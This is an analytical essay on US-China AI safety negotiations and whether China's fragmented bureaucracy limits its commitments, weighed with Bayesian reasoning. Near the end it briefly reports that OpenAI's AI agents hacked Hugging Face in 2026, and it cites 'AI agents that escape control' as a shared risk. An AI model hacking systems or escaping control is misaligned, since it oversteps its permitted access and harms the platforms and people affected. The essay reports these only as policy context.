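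When American technology leaders called for slower AI development in the interest of safety in 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times. This is the clearest public sign that Beijing is unwilling to accept at least one kind of restraint. It rejected the idea even though limits on the most advanced models would at first fall mainly on American companies, which a country that was behind might welcome. The reaction is weaker evidence about smaller commitments, such as exchanging methods for testing models, which would not slow anyone down very much.

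American controls on chip exports give China a motive to hold out. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that Chinese officials objected to the controls in Geneva and proposed joint research projects on AI. They also resisted American attempts to discuss the risks of AI separately from the controls. Those risks seemed abstract or distant to many Chinese experts, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies. If Beijing thinks that Washington badly wants a safety commitment, it has good reason to withhold one until it gets something in return.

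*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) advises Washington not to trade chips for safety promises. If Washington follows that advice, a Chinese government that is holding out for chips will keep refusing to make those promises, and will look the same as one that would not agree on any terms. Export controls may also have become less of an obstacle to meeting. Greer said they were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in New York, but The Straits Times reported fresh friction over them at the Shenzhen summit two months later.

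Secrecy is a stronger reason to refuse outright, especially on military uses. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That published view is unlikely to reassure Chinese security officials. Any promise the Americans could check would have to reveal something about how Chinese systems work or what they can do, and the weaker side in a military competition often has more to lose by exposing its weaknesses. Secrecy also matters for civilian models. American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of systematically copying the abilities of American models by training on those models' answers, which Beijing denies. Detailed disclosures about a Chinese model could give the accusers new evidence.

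Beijing also prefers to make AI rules at the United Nations rather than in talks with Washington. China-US Focus describes a Chinese effort to strengthen the UN's role in governing AI, partly to stop the American government or American companies from having a decisive influence. China can also win support there from developing countries that have no leading AI companies. A private bargain with Washington would do little for either aim, and it might make China look like one of two powers dividing up the technology.

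These preferences give Beijing reasons to avoid particular commitments to the United States, but they do not show that it opposes AI safety. At the time of the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China has also begun to invest more in safety research. Singer cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks. A co-founder of the American company Anthropic described the results as similar to his own company's.

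### Who makes this argument

No author appears to have argued in full that Beijing uses its divided bureaucracy as a tactic in the AI talks. Several writers support the claim that Beijing has been unwilling to commit, but they do not say that it uses its bureaucracy as an excuse.

Singer says the Geneva talks failed because the two sides expected different conversations and each sent people suited to its own. This supports the idea that the Chinese delegation reflected its leaders' priorities, but Singer does not claim that Beijing chose diplomats because they would be unable to commit. Project Syndicate comes somewhat closer to that claim, arguing that politics comes first for Beijing and that China's view of its relations with the United States at a given moment will determine which agreements are possible. But it also says that both governments face institutional limits. McGuire thinks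 the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support.

Solomon's *Chinese Negotiating Behavior* (1995), a study that was originally secret, draws on the official American record of talks with China. It covers high-level political negotiations by leaders such as Mao Zedong, Zhou Enlai and Deng Xiaoping. They could hardly claim that a ministry was stopping them, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what the head of an MFA department would say.

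*Chinese Official Negotiators* (2012) sorts officials into four types, including the "avoiding negotiator", which seems to fit the tactical reading well. But the study also treats China's bureaucracy as one of four influences on how officials negotiate, along with Confucian culture, revolutionary culture and international conventions. An official may therefore avoid commitments because of the system he works in, which would be consistent with the constraint reading. The study also predicted, at the very start of Xi's time in power, that Chinese negotiators would become more interested in solving problems as the country opened up.

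There is good reason to think that Beijing does not want some of the commitments Washington might ask for. But the claim that it deliberately uses divided authority to avoid them rests mostly on inference from bargaining theory and from cases involving other countries.

### Why would Beijing need an excuse?

The main objection is that Beijing often refuses proposals openly, so it has little need to invent an obstructive ministry as an excuse. It declined to sign an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI that more than 50 other governments supported. It openly suspended talks on nuclear arms control in 2024, and its foreign ministry did not blame another agency when it rejected calls to slow AI down.

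One answer is that refusing a modest safety measure would embarrass Beijing much more than refusing an American declaration does. Project Syndicate points out that each government wants the rest of the world to see it taking part in dialogue. China presents itself as the champion of international cooperation on AI, so it would look hypocritical if it flatly rejected, say, a proposal to share information about dangerous accidents. Sending a delegation with no authority to accept the proposal would let it avoid both the commitment and the embarrassment.

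Beijing also has a wider relationship with Washington to protect. The Straits Times reported that the presidents' meetings in 2026 produced a plan for lower tariffs on $30 billion of trade and extended the two countries' trade truce to 10 January 2027. A blunt refusal on AI might harm the other negotiations, but a delay probably would not. Delaying would also let China change its mind later, for example if Washington became willing to relax its chip controls.

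These are good reasons to avoid an open refusal, but they do not explain why Beijing would use divided authority as its excuse. It could agree to a vague principle, promise to study the proposal, or move the subject to the next meeting. None of these would require a Chinese official to suggest that ministries can obstruct Xi Jinping, who has spent more than a decade concentrating power. Blaming divided authority would be embarrassing in a way that blaming staffing is not, which may be why no public example of Beijing doing so has emerged.

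This objection is weaker for staffing, which takes little effort to use as a tactic. Chinese leaders have to send someone anyway, and they can avoid a commitment just by keeping that official's instructions narrow. But the tactic would work only as long as the Americans accepted the delegation. They could ask the negotiator to call Beijing for new instructions, or insist that someone from the responsible agency attend the next round.

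A more basic problem is that a government needs an excuse only when someone is asking it for something. Washington has had little interest in the talks for much of the time since Geneva, so Beijing may have faced no specific request to evade.

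## How to tell inability from unwillingness

China has promised little in its AI talks with the United States, but this is about equally likely whether ministries can hold up any specific promise or Beijing does not want to make one. The lack of commitments therefore favours neither explanation, and another year of vague statements would not change that.

It is more useful to look for situations where inability and unwillingness would lead to different outcomes. For example, involving fewer agencies should help a negotiator who really lacks authority, but it would make little difference if his leaders did not want a deal. Public evidence allows at least six such comparisons.

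American conduct can distort all of these tests. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the Washington summit in September 2026, Trump told reporters the United States would not put the brakes on AI. Referring to the American lead over China, he said, "I'm not looking to open it up." If Washington offers little, Beijing may refuse simply because the deal is poor.

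### Divided by design

In an appendix to its guide, Asia Society calls China's system for governing AI "fragmented by design". Several agencies pursue overlapping agendas while checking one another's authority. Asia Society thinks this pattern has strengthened since the 2022 Party congress, because Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders instead of putting all of AI under one chain of command.

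This suggests that the division does bind negotiators, but that China's leaders created or tolerated it and could end it. Xi could have domestic reasons for keeping it. Rival agencies may report problems that a single AI ministry would hide, and dividing authority prevents any one colleague from gaining control over all of a powerful technology.

Whether China is unable or unwilling depends on the level of government. The negotiator is unable to commit, while the leader who could give him that power is unwilling to, perhaps only because he does not think an AI agreement is worth the trouble of reorganising his government.

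Under the by-design reading, the leader keeps his agencies divided for domestic reasons and might still welcome a narrow promise that needed only one order from him. Under the tactical reading, he is using the division to avoid that promise, so he would not welcome it.

There is little evidence that anyone intended the division. Asia Society infers a design from how Xi has distributed portfolios, but cites no document or official explaining his purpose. It also finds that authority over frontier models is scattered in Washington. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, cannot stop a company from releasing one, and no agency clearly decides when a model's abilities require a government review. Asia Society does not treat the division in Washington as deliberate, and the one in Beijing may not be deliberate either.

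### Does delay affect every topic, or only those Beijing dislikes?

If ministries cause the delay, it should grow with the number of ministries involved, even on subjects Beijing is keen on. If Beijing is unwilling, the delay should depend on what it wants, even when a single office could carry out the promise.

The most revealing topics are ones Beijing likes but needs many agencies to carry out. In Geneva, for example, Chinese officials proposed joint research projects. If Washington accepted such a proposal and it then stalled in Chinese ministries for a year, a bargaining tactic would be a poor explanation. If the ministries acted within weeks, they would have shown that they can work together when their leaders want something.

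The two causes are harder to separate on most topics. Beijing has good reasons to keep its military systems and its most capable models secret, and powerful security bodies also want a say on these subjects, so delay could reflect either unwillingness or inability.

It is also circular to infer that Beijing dislikes a topic because it has been slow to act on it, so we need a separate measure of what it wants. Policy documents could provide one. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) searched more than 40 American and Chinese documents on AI policy and corporate governance for common ground. If a subject is prominent in Chinese policy documents but stalls in the talks, something other than dislike may be holding it up. But a government that endorses something in a published policy may still be unwilling to sign a commitment on the same subject.

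Agencies can also cause selective delay on their own. Putnam observed that the group with the greatest interest in an issue is likely to take the most extreme position. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, for example, the US Defense Department felt most strongly about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. He warned that if each group sets its country's position on its own issue, the other side will almost certainly find the whole package unacceptable. So when Beijing appears to dislike a topic, the objection may come from one ministry that nobody has overruled.

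### Do the same bodies coordinate at home?

Chinese agencies issue joint rules on AI within China, which require some of the same cooperation as a promise to a foreign government. If the bureaucracy is too divided to make promises abroad, it should also produce domestic rules late or in a weakened form. If instead the CAC, MIIT and the public security ministry agreed on a demanding domestic rule within months, but did not agree on a modest promise to the United States in two years, unwillingness would look more likely.

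This comparison works only if the same bodies are involved in both cases. A rule that the CAC and MIIT have signed is no evidence of what the PLA would accept. The Ministry of State Security might not care how companies label AI-generated videos, but it would care a great deal about telling Americans about a cyber incident.

Promises to foreigners are also harder to settle than domestic rules. As Putnam explains, both countries must approve an identical text, so neither can amend it at home without reopening the negotiation. When Chinese agencies disagree about a domestic rule, they can trade changes until all of them accept it, and revise it later if it works badly. But they would have to accept or reject a text negotiated with the Americans as written.

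Outsiders mostly see the domestic rules that succeeded. If three ministries fought over a draft for years and then dropped it, the public might never know, so China's domestic coordination probably looks smoother than it is. Some of the successful rules may also have had a senior leader's backing from the start. Those rules would show that the agencies can cooperate under orders, which the by-design reading accepts, but not that a negotiator could get them to cooperate without orders.

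### Does China promise others what it refuses Washington?

Chinese negotiators need consent from much the same agencies whichever country they are dealing with. If those agencies prevent them from promising Washington that China will report serious AI incidents within 48 hours, they should also prevent them from promising this to the European Union. If China made that promise to others but refused to make it to the United States, inability would not explain the refusal.

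However, the promises must be similar in substance. A declaration written for almost 200 countries is usually vaguer than a bilateral agreement, and few of those countries could check whether China was complying. Other governments may also offer something in return that Washington will not.

China's preference for the United Nations and for Xi's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization can make the comparison misleading. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that the United States had rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies, so Xi's proposal also helped him present China as an alternative to the United States.

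Supporting a UN process may require very little of China. Geopolitechs complained after the Geneva talks that the UN had still not produced a treaty on cybersecurity or data governance. China's enthusiasm for such a process is therefore poor evidence that its agencies could agree on anything specific.

If China refuses to make a promise to anyone, its agencies may be unable to agree on it, or its leaders may dislike it no matter who asks. This test can therefore provide strong evidence against the view that China's divided bureaucracy is a real limit, but little evidence for it.

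### Once Xi decides, do the agencies deliver?

If divided authority is mainly an excuse, an agreement should follow quickly after Xi makes a clear decision, and the agencies should carry it out. If it is a real limit, the haggling should continue after he decides, and some promises should go unfulfilled. If the division is by design, the agencies should deliver quickly when an order is enough, but slowly when China must first build something, such as a skilled testing body.

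Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, in which it breaks one because people at home refuse their approval or cooperation. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for instance, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress would not approve the change. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, was similarly unable to keep his promise to Richard Nixon about textiles.

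Inability and unwillingness call for different precautions. A country that fears deliberate cheating may want inspections, or may hold back its own concessions until the other side has acted. If it fears that a negotiator cannot deliver, it would do better to check that he has the necessary consent before anyone signs. Putnam found that the governments at the 1978 Bonn summit worried much more about whether the others could deliver than about whether they would cheat. They negotiated the agreement very carefully but included no safeguards against cheating, such as a fixed sequence of concessions.

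Suppose China failed to answer an American warning on the incident channel. Xi might have ordered the silence, or the Ministry of State Security might have withheld the message from him. China's explanation would not settle which had happened, but its later actions might be better evidence. Xi would probably punish someone or change the procedure if the ministry had withheld the message. If he had ordered the silence, he would have no reason to do either, except for show.

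A quick agreement can be misleading if it contains little. The presidents agreed to the incident channel within a week of Bessent's account of the American proposal. During the same visit they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but CBS News found that China's one-page statement gave few details. Asia Society argues that a leader's endorsement alone produces "a channel rather than a process", because agencies still have to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise whatever follows.

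Chinese commentary also treats the agreements as unfinished. After the Shenzhen meeting, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that working teams should make sure the two presidents' understandings were put into practice, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Judging how fast the agencies deliver therefore means measuring how long an arrangement takes to work, which may be much longer than the leaders take to announce it.

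It can also be unclear what the leader decided. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting went further than China's and included an agreement that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. If the PLA then changed nothing, anyone relying on Bessent's account might think the PLA was defying Xi, when Xi may never have given it an order.

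### Does Beijing try to remove the obstacle?

If China's leaders wanted an agreement and divisions among their ministries were preventing one, they would presumably try to fix the problem. For example, they could name one official to speak for every agency, settle positions before each round of talks, or give a testing body the power to demand information from companies. If they found the divisions useful, they would leave them alone or make changes that looked good but had little effect.

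Asia Society suggests watching whether Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joins the Chinese team. It also hopes the talks will push China to concentrate its testing of frontier models in a few members of CnAISDA and give them more power. The second step would be much better evidence of effort because it would require money and probably a fight among agencies, whereas adding a respected scientist to a delegation requires almost nothing.

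A lack of visible effort is weak evidence of unwillingness. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years, and Chinese leaders may have begun in private, where outsiders could easily miss a serious attempt at coordination. Visible reform could also mislead observers, because Beijing might reorganise AI policy for domestic reasons and make foreign agreements easier only by accident.

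The same test gives an odd result when applied to Washington. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, according to Asia Society, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its model evaluations. An analyst in Beijing might conclude that Washington was keeping its best technical counterpart weak to avoid commitments. Most American observers would blame domestic politics. Politics within the Chinese government could equally explain why Beijing has not fixed its own problems.

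### Does China accept an offer that needs only one body?

Washington could test whether the divided bureaucracy is a real limit by asking for something that a single Chinese agency could deliver. If the difficulty is getting many agencies to consent, Beijing should be much more likely to accept this request than one that needs several agencies. If Beijing does not want the commitment, it will probably refuse anyway or find a new objection.

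One possibility would be for experts working under the CAC to exchange methods with CAISI for checking whether a model could help someone to make a biological weapon, without either side giving access to its models. Others have proposed similar subjects:

- Sheehan leans towards discussing the best ways to test models for threats that cross borders.
- An article published by Tsinghua CISS recommends a structured discussion of shared risks over an attempt to cover every part of AI governance at once. It suggests using the categories in the *International AI Safety Report*, which are misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks.
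- Asia Society thinks that work on weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest place to start, because neither government wants AI to spread the ability to make them. It considers AI-enabled hacking a much more sensitive subject, given American accusations about Chinese cyber operations.

Hardly any offer involves only one agency. The security ministries might want a say in any conversation with American officials about weapons, and the Foreign Ministry would expect to take part. If China refused an offer that seemed to need only one agency, the Americans might have miscounted the agencies involved.

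The CAC might also have its own reasons to refuse. Putnam points out that people who lose little without an agreement are more sceptical of any proposal. The CAC would lose very little if its exchanges with Americans came to nothing, and it could get into trouble if they went wrong. Xi might then want an exchange that the CAC, the only agency that had to agree to it, did not want.

Accepting a trivial offer would not prove much. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that both sides might want to begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results. A government avoiding serious promises on AI might accept a harmless one for the same reason. A useful offer would therefore be easy for China to organise but involve a serious enough commitment that an unwilling government would want to turn it down.

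### How far a finding should change our minds

None of these tests can prove a reading, but their results can make one more likely. Bayes' rule shows by how much. In its odds form, the rule is:

Odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability of the tactical reading divided by that of the constraint reading. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the tactical reading is right, divided by its probability if the constraint reading is right. To estimate these last two probabilities, Fairfield and Charman (2025) recommend in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* imagining, for each explanation, a world where it is true and asking how surprising the finding would be there.

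Suppose we start out thinking the two readings are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1, and China then rejects an offer that needed only the CAC's consent. If we judge that this rejection had a probability of 0.6 under the tactical reading and 0.2 under the constraint reading, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of the tactical reading.

Suppose we also learn that a meeting ended without a joint statement, and we give this a probability of 0.3 under both readings. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds do not change. The outcome was fairly unlikely, but it does not help us choose between the readings.

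People who start with different opinions can use the same finding. Someone who started out favouring the constraint reading by 4 to 1 would, after the rejected offer, favour it by only 4 to 3. They would still disagree with someone who had started at even odds, but both would have shifted their odds in the same direction by the same factor.

A finding can be consistent with both readings and still favour one of them. Fairfield and Charman give the example of Australia's policy on the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty. John Howard's government justified its refusal to ratify by pointing out that the United States had stayed out. A government really worried about other countries shirking would be expected to say this, but it was also a convenient argument for one that opposed the treaty for domestic reasons. Fairfield and Charman judged it only weak to moderate evidence for the worry about shirking.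 In 2007 a Labor government took office and ratified the treaty, although the United States was still outside it, which they considered strong evidence that domestic politics mattered more.

If a Chinese official blames the ministries for China's refusal to make a promise, that is only weak evidence that they were responsible. A stronger test would be a case where China's leaders changed their minds about the promise while the ministries stayed as divided as before. If an agreement quickly followed, the division probably hadn't been the obstacle.

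The by-design reading complicates the calculation because it matches the constraint reading on negotiators but not on leaders. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advise researchers to define specific rival explanations that do not overlap, and to compare how likely the evidence is under each. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all three readings start out equally likely and the rejected offer has a probability of 0.4 under the by-design reading. After the rejection, the tactical reading would have a probability of one half, the by-design reading one third, and the constraint reading one sixth.

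Related findings are easy to count twice. A second newspaper report of the same rejected offer should hardly change the odds, because once one newspaper has reported the refusal, another report is likely whichever reading is right. If we treated the two reports as separate findings, we would multiply by 3 twice and get odds of 9 to 1. One event can also fit several of the six tests, but it should still count only once. The incident channel, for example, could count as a quick agreement after Xi's decision, as an effort to improve coordination, and as an offer that needed few agencies.

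*Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) responds to doubts about how researchers should apply the method and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Fairfield and Charman accept that putting numbers on this kind of evidence is partly arbitrary. But the numbers can help two analysts who disagree about Beijing find out whether they started from different odds or disagree sharply about how often a divided bureaucracy would have rejected the offer.

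### Evidence from inside the government

Documents from inside the Chinese government would be much more useful than anything in the public record. For example, a draft promise on incident reports, with each ministry's comments, might show that Xi approved the promise and the Ministry of State Security then blocked it. That would make a bargaining tactic very unlikely. An instruction to blame the ministries for a refusal Xi had already decided on would be equally strong evidence of a tactic.

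Such documents may not appear for decades, if ever. Chinese agencies keep their internal debates secret, and officials who disclose them risk prison. Researchers can seldom interview officials senior enough to fill the gap, as scholars studying China's energy bureaucracy in the 1980s found.

Memoirs may come sooner, usually after the author retires, but they are harder to trust. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as the fact that a particular person made a claim, then asking how likely that person was to make it under each explanation. A retired negotiator might well write that the ministries had constrained him even if they had not, because this would excuse his failure without criticising Xi. An admission that he had exaggerated their objections would be much stronger evidence, because he would have little reason to make it if it were untrue.

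## The record on frontier models

The public record on civilian AI is short. It contains a few official meetings with the Americans, some domestic rules, a dialogue with Britain, a new safety association and an agreement to set up an incident channel. Most of this should only slightly change the odds that China's divided bureaucracy is a real limit rather than a bargaining tactic, and some of it is better evidence about Washington than about Beijing.

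### Geneva, May 2024

The Chinese summary of the first dialogue, which Geopolitechs translated, lists both delegations.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Yang Tao, head of the MFA's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology |
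| Other bodies present | MOST, NDRC, CAC, MIIT and the Party's central foreign affairs office | Commerce Department |

China brought the four civilian bodies that matter most for frontier models, including the CAC, which runs the testing system. The CAC's presence made it harder for China to claim that the right people were absent. However, the summary names only Yang, so we don't know how senior the others were. A junior CAC official could have explained the testing rules but not offered to change them. The delegation also lacked the ministries of public security and state security, which would want a say in any promise to report incidents.

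The MFA's North America department was an obvious choice to lead the Geneva talks because it manages relations with Washington, and the meeting grew out of the summit between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. This fits Project Syndicate's view that Beijing saw Geneva mainly as part of that relationship. The MFA's arms control department might seem a better choice for talks about a dangerous technology, but Asia Society points out that arms controllers did not run the American delegation either.

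Beijing's choice of department is very little evidence of whether it deliberately sent officials who could not make commitments. The arms control department might have brought more expertise, but it is also just one department of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and could not have committed the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) either. The CAC's presence is slight evidence against a staffing tactic.

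*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) compared the two governments' summaries of the talks. The American spokesperson cited misuse of AI by China without specifying what she meant, and said Washington wanted to keep talking as part of "responsibly managing competition". China wanted the United Nations to lead AI governance.

Neither summary mentions a specific proposal that the other side turned down, or a Chinese ministry whose consent was missing. The Geneva talks produced no commitment, but we can't call that a refusal without knowing what the Americans asked for. That outcome is about equally likely whether China's divided bureaucracy is a real limit or a bargaining tactic.

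### Joint rules at home

Chinese agencies have cooperated on binding AI rules when the rules applied only in China. The clearest case is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which cover chatbots and similar products. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. It published the final version on 13 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

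Seven bodies issued the final text: the CAC, the NDRC, the education ministry, MOST, MIIT, the public security ministry and the broadcasting regulator. They included all four domestic agencies that went to Geneva. The seven took about three months to turn a public draft into a joint rule.

They also weakened the draft, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate and retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. In the final version, they asked companies to take effective measures to improve the data, dropped the three-month deadline, and exempted models that companies did not offer to the public.

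This might be the result of ministries bargaining over the text, which would fit the constraint reading. But Sheehan writes that China's top leaders changed their minds in the same period. They were alarmed by the United States' lead and wanted to encourage technology companies after two years of cracking down on them. They apparently gave the NDRC its coordinating role as part of this change, and since mid-2023 it has been listed second among the signatories of major AI rules. The leaders may have wanted a softer rule and used the NDRC to get it.

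In either case, the agencies finished the job quickly. They also completed another rule despite a change in the lead agency. MOST led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews in sensitive fields such as AI, but MIIT had taken over by the time the final regulation appeared in 2025.

The 2023 measures are moderate evidence that these agencies can agree on something specific about AI despite their divisions. They fit the tactical and by-design readings better than the constraint reading, at least for a promise that the civilian regulators could keep by themselves. For instance, China could promise to keep testing models before release. The CAC already requires this, so the agencies would have to change almost nothing.

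Such a promise might not interest Washington much, though. According to Sheehan, the CAC has mostly tested for politically unacceptable content, and it and the bodies under it have turned to risks such as AI-enabled cyberattacks only in the past two years or so. The measures are also poor evidence about a promise to share test results with Americans, because the Ministry of State Security did not sign them and they did not require anyone to show a foreign government how a Chinese model worked.

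The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 deals more directly with frontier risks. The national standards committee TC260 and the cybersecurity centre CNCERT issued it on 15 September 2025, a year after the first version, and added a system for grading risks. Asia Society considers the framework the closest thing China has to an official list of the dangers of frontier models. Sheehan reports that it now guides the drafting of new technical standards, many of them led by a new TC260 working group on AI safety and security.

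The framework is a weaker test of coordination than the 2023 measures because TC260 and CNCERT both work under the CAC. They could publish it without resolving a dispute between ministries, and it does not bind companies. But it gave Beijing a detailed official position on extreme risks before the talks resumed.

That position overlaps with what the Americans wanted to discuss. On 21 September 2026, Bessent told CNBC he hoped the two countries could agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and misuse by non-state groups, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold more AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months"). The Chinese framework covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks. If the two sides fail to produce even a short list of shared risks, divided authority will be a weak explanation, because the CAC's own bodies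 have already written most of that list.

### The dialogue with Britain

China held a similar meeting with Britain in Beijing on 20 May 2025, a year after Geneva. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Sun Xiaobo, head of the ministry's arms control department, led it with Chris Jones, a director at the British foreign office. The NDRC, MOST, MIIT and CAC all sent officials, as they had to Geneva.

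The British meeting is close to a natural experiment. The same four agencies took part, but a different MFA department was in charge, and Britain was less of a rival than the United States. If having the wrong department in charge had been the main problem in Geneva, the British meeting should have made noticeably more progress. If Beijing was avoiding promises to Washington in particular, it might also have offered Britain more.

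The British meeting produced slightly more. According to the Chinese account, the two sides agreed to coordinate on global AI governance, advance the UN's Global Digital Compact, and help developing countries build their abilities. The account contains no complaint about British restrictions.

But the two governments did not publicly commit to test a model, report an incident or hand over any information, and they set no date for another meeting. China already promoted the shared aims at the United Nations, so agreeing to them required little from the NDRC or the CAC.

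The similar result makes it less likely that the choice of the North America department explains the outcome in Geneva. It also slightly favours the view that China's divided bureaucracy is a real limit over the claim that Beijing singles out Washington. However, Britain may not have asked for anything specific, and it had much less to offer than the United States, which could relax its chip controls. China might also dislike making such promises to anyone.

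China's choice of envoys for two summits is another reason not to read too much into staffing. It sent a vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, to the AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023, but a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the one in Paris in 2025. Sheehan reports that Chinese leaders thought Britain had invited them at the last minute, whereas France had sent an early invitation addressed to the country's leader. The seniority of a Chinese delegate may therefore depend on how the hosts treated China as well as on what Beijing was willing to promise.

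### A coordinator and a safety association

China has made at least two changes that could have helped it negotiate. In the smaller one, the MFA gave its arms control department the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministry. The department's head now holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs.

This should keep different parts of the MFA from telling foreigners different things. But the coordinator has no power over the NDRC or the CAC, so he can't make an offer that needs their cooperation. The change was also easy to make, since it took nothing away from another ministry. It hardly favours either reading, because a government trying hard to remove the obstacle might have started this way, and so might one that only wanted a presentable official to send to meetings.

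In 2024, China's agencies competed for control of a safety institute. This was a more serious test because they had something to gain. The contest ended with the creation of CnAISDA, which came too late for the first meeting of the American-led network.

CnAISDA has impressive members, including institutes at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies linked to MIIT. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, helped bring them together.

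It is also unclear who is in charge. CnAISDA is not formally part of the government, though Sheehan and others were told that it is under the NDRC. Sheehan can't tell whether it has any power beyond what its members already had. Because the association does no testing itself, an American official who wanted to compare results would still have to work out which member to talk to. One member, the Beijing Academy, might be off limits because the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025.

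The contest over ownership is the best civilian evidence that China's divided bureaucracy is a real limit, because it is a good deal more likely if the limit is real than if it is a bargaining tactic. But Sheehan's account is second-hand, and China's leaders may have preferred a loose association, so the contest should raise confidence in a real limit moderately at most.

More than a year after CnAISDA's launch, Asia Society still found no Chinese body with clear power to evaluate frontier models. The leadership had time to settle the argument by then, so its failure to do so looks more like a choice, or at least a low priority, than a real constraint.

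China also had less reason to hurry. The meeting it had hoped to attend was over, and the new American administration wasn't asking for a Chinese counterpart. According to the Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. A stronger Chinese institute would therefore have had few Americans to talk to.

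### The change of lead in 2026

When the talks resumed, Beijing appeared at least as keen as Washington. Asia Society noted that China announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, while the American government had issued no matching statement. Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, had reportedly helped Bessent arrange the dialogue before the presidents met.

Sheehan thought the NDRC would be a logical choice to lead for China, the MFA's arms control department a likely one, and the finance ministry a possible co-leader because of Liao's early role. By September, the leadership had instead put AI into the existing trade talks, under He Lifeng.

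So within about four months, China's leaders had given the subject to a much more senior official in a different part of the government, with no public sign of a fight over it. This suggests that the Geneva delegation's weakness was not permanent, since the leaders could send someone stronger when they wanted to. That counts against the simplest version of the constraint reading, in which the leaders can do little about their negotiators' lack of authority.

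But choosing a new spokesman is much easier than giving him power over the people who must carry out a promise. He Lifeng still doesn't run the CAC, and Beijing hasn't announced that he has any authority over model testing. The change is also partly a response to Trump putting Bessent in charge. He Lifeng was already Bessent's regular counterpart on trade, which was one reason Sheehan had called him the most logical match.

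The by-design reading fits this slightly better than the other two. The leaders improved the delegation quickly, which counts against the view that Beijing staffs the talks to fail, but they left the bureaucracy beneath it divided. Beijing might still have picked He Lifeng because his responsibilities are limited, but that would be a risky way to avoid commitments, since a negotiator of his rank can call Xi's office more easily than a department head can.

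AI remained a small part of the September talks. A MOFCOM spokesperson's statement to reporters on the round, reported by Global Times, was mostly about tariffs, new councils for trade and investment, and an earlier trade arrangement. It included only one sentence on the AI dialogue. The trade channel gave AI a powerful negotiator who also had many other issues to cover.

### An incident channel without details

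The incident channel is the two countries' most specific agreement on civilian AI. Bessent described the American proposal for it on 20 September, as The Business Times reported, and the presidents agreed to it within the week.

Beijing's quick acceptance of the channel counts a little against the strongest versions of both readings, the bargaining tactic and the real limit. Beijing could have offered to study the idea until November if it were determined to avoid every specific arrangement, and it would have struggled to accept so quickly if its ministries had to approve every detail first. However, the two sides may have discussed the channel in private for months, and agreeing to set one up required much less consent than agreeing how to use it.

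In mid-November the two governments had still not said who would staff the channel or which incidents it would cover. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The two governments need to settle which AI incidents they would have to warn each other about. In 2026, AI agents from the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI tools. Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers while discussing the new channel on CNBC. Nobody has said publicly whether Washington would have to warn Beijing about a similar case, or only about one that threatened Chinese computers. If the agents belonged to a Chinese company, the CAC and the two security ministries might disagree about whether Beijing had to warn Washington.

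There is no evidence that Chinese ministries caused the missing details. The US government has not published a threshold or named an office either, and both governments might have agreed on the details and kept them secret. Until one side explains what happened, the gaps are about equally likely whether China's divided bureaucracy was a real limit, a bargaining tactic or not a factor.

The disagreement over the dialogue's name deserves even less weight. Bessent called it the "US-China AI dialogue" on 20 September, less than a week before the White House switched to "super intelligence". Trump has since said Xi likes his term too. The change began in Washington and has no obvious connection to how China divides authority.

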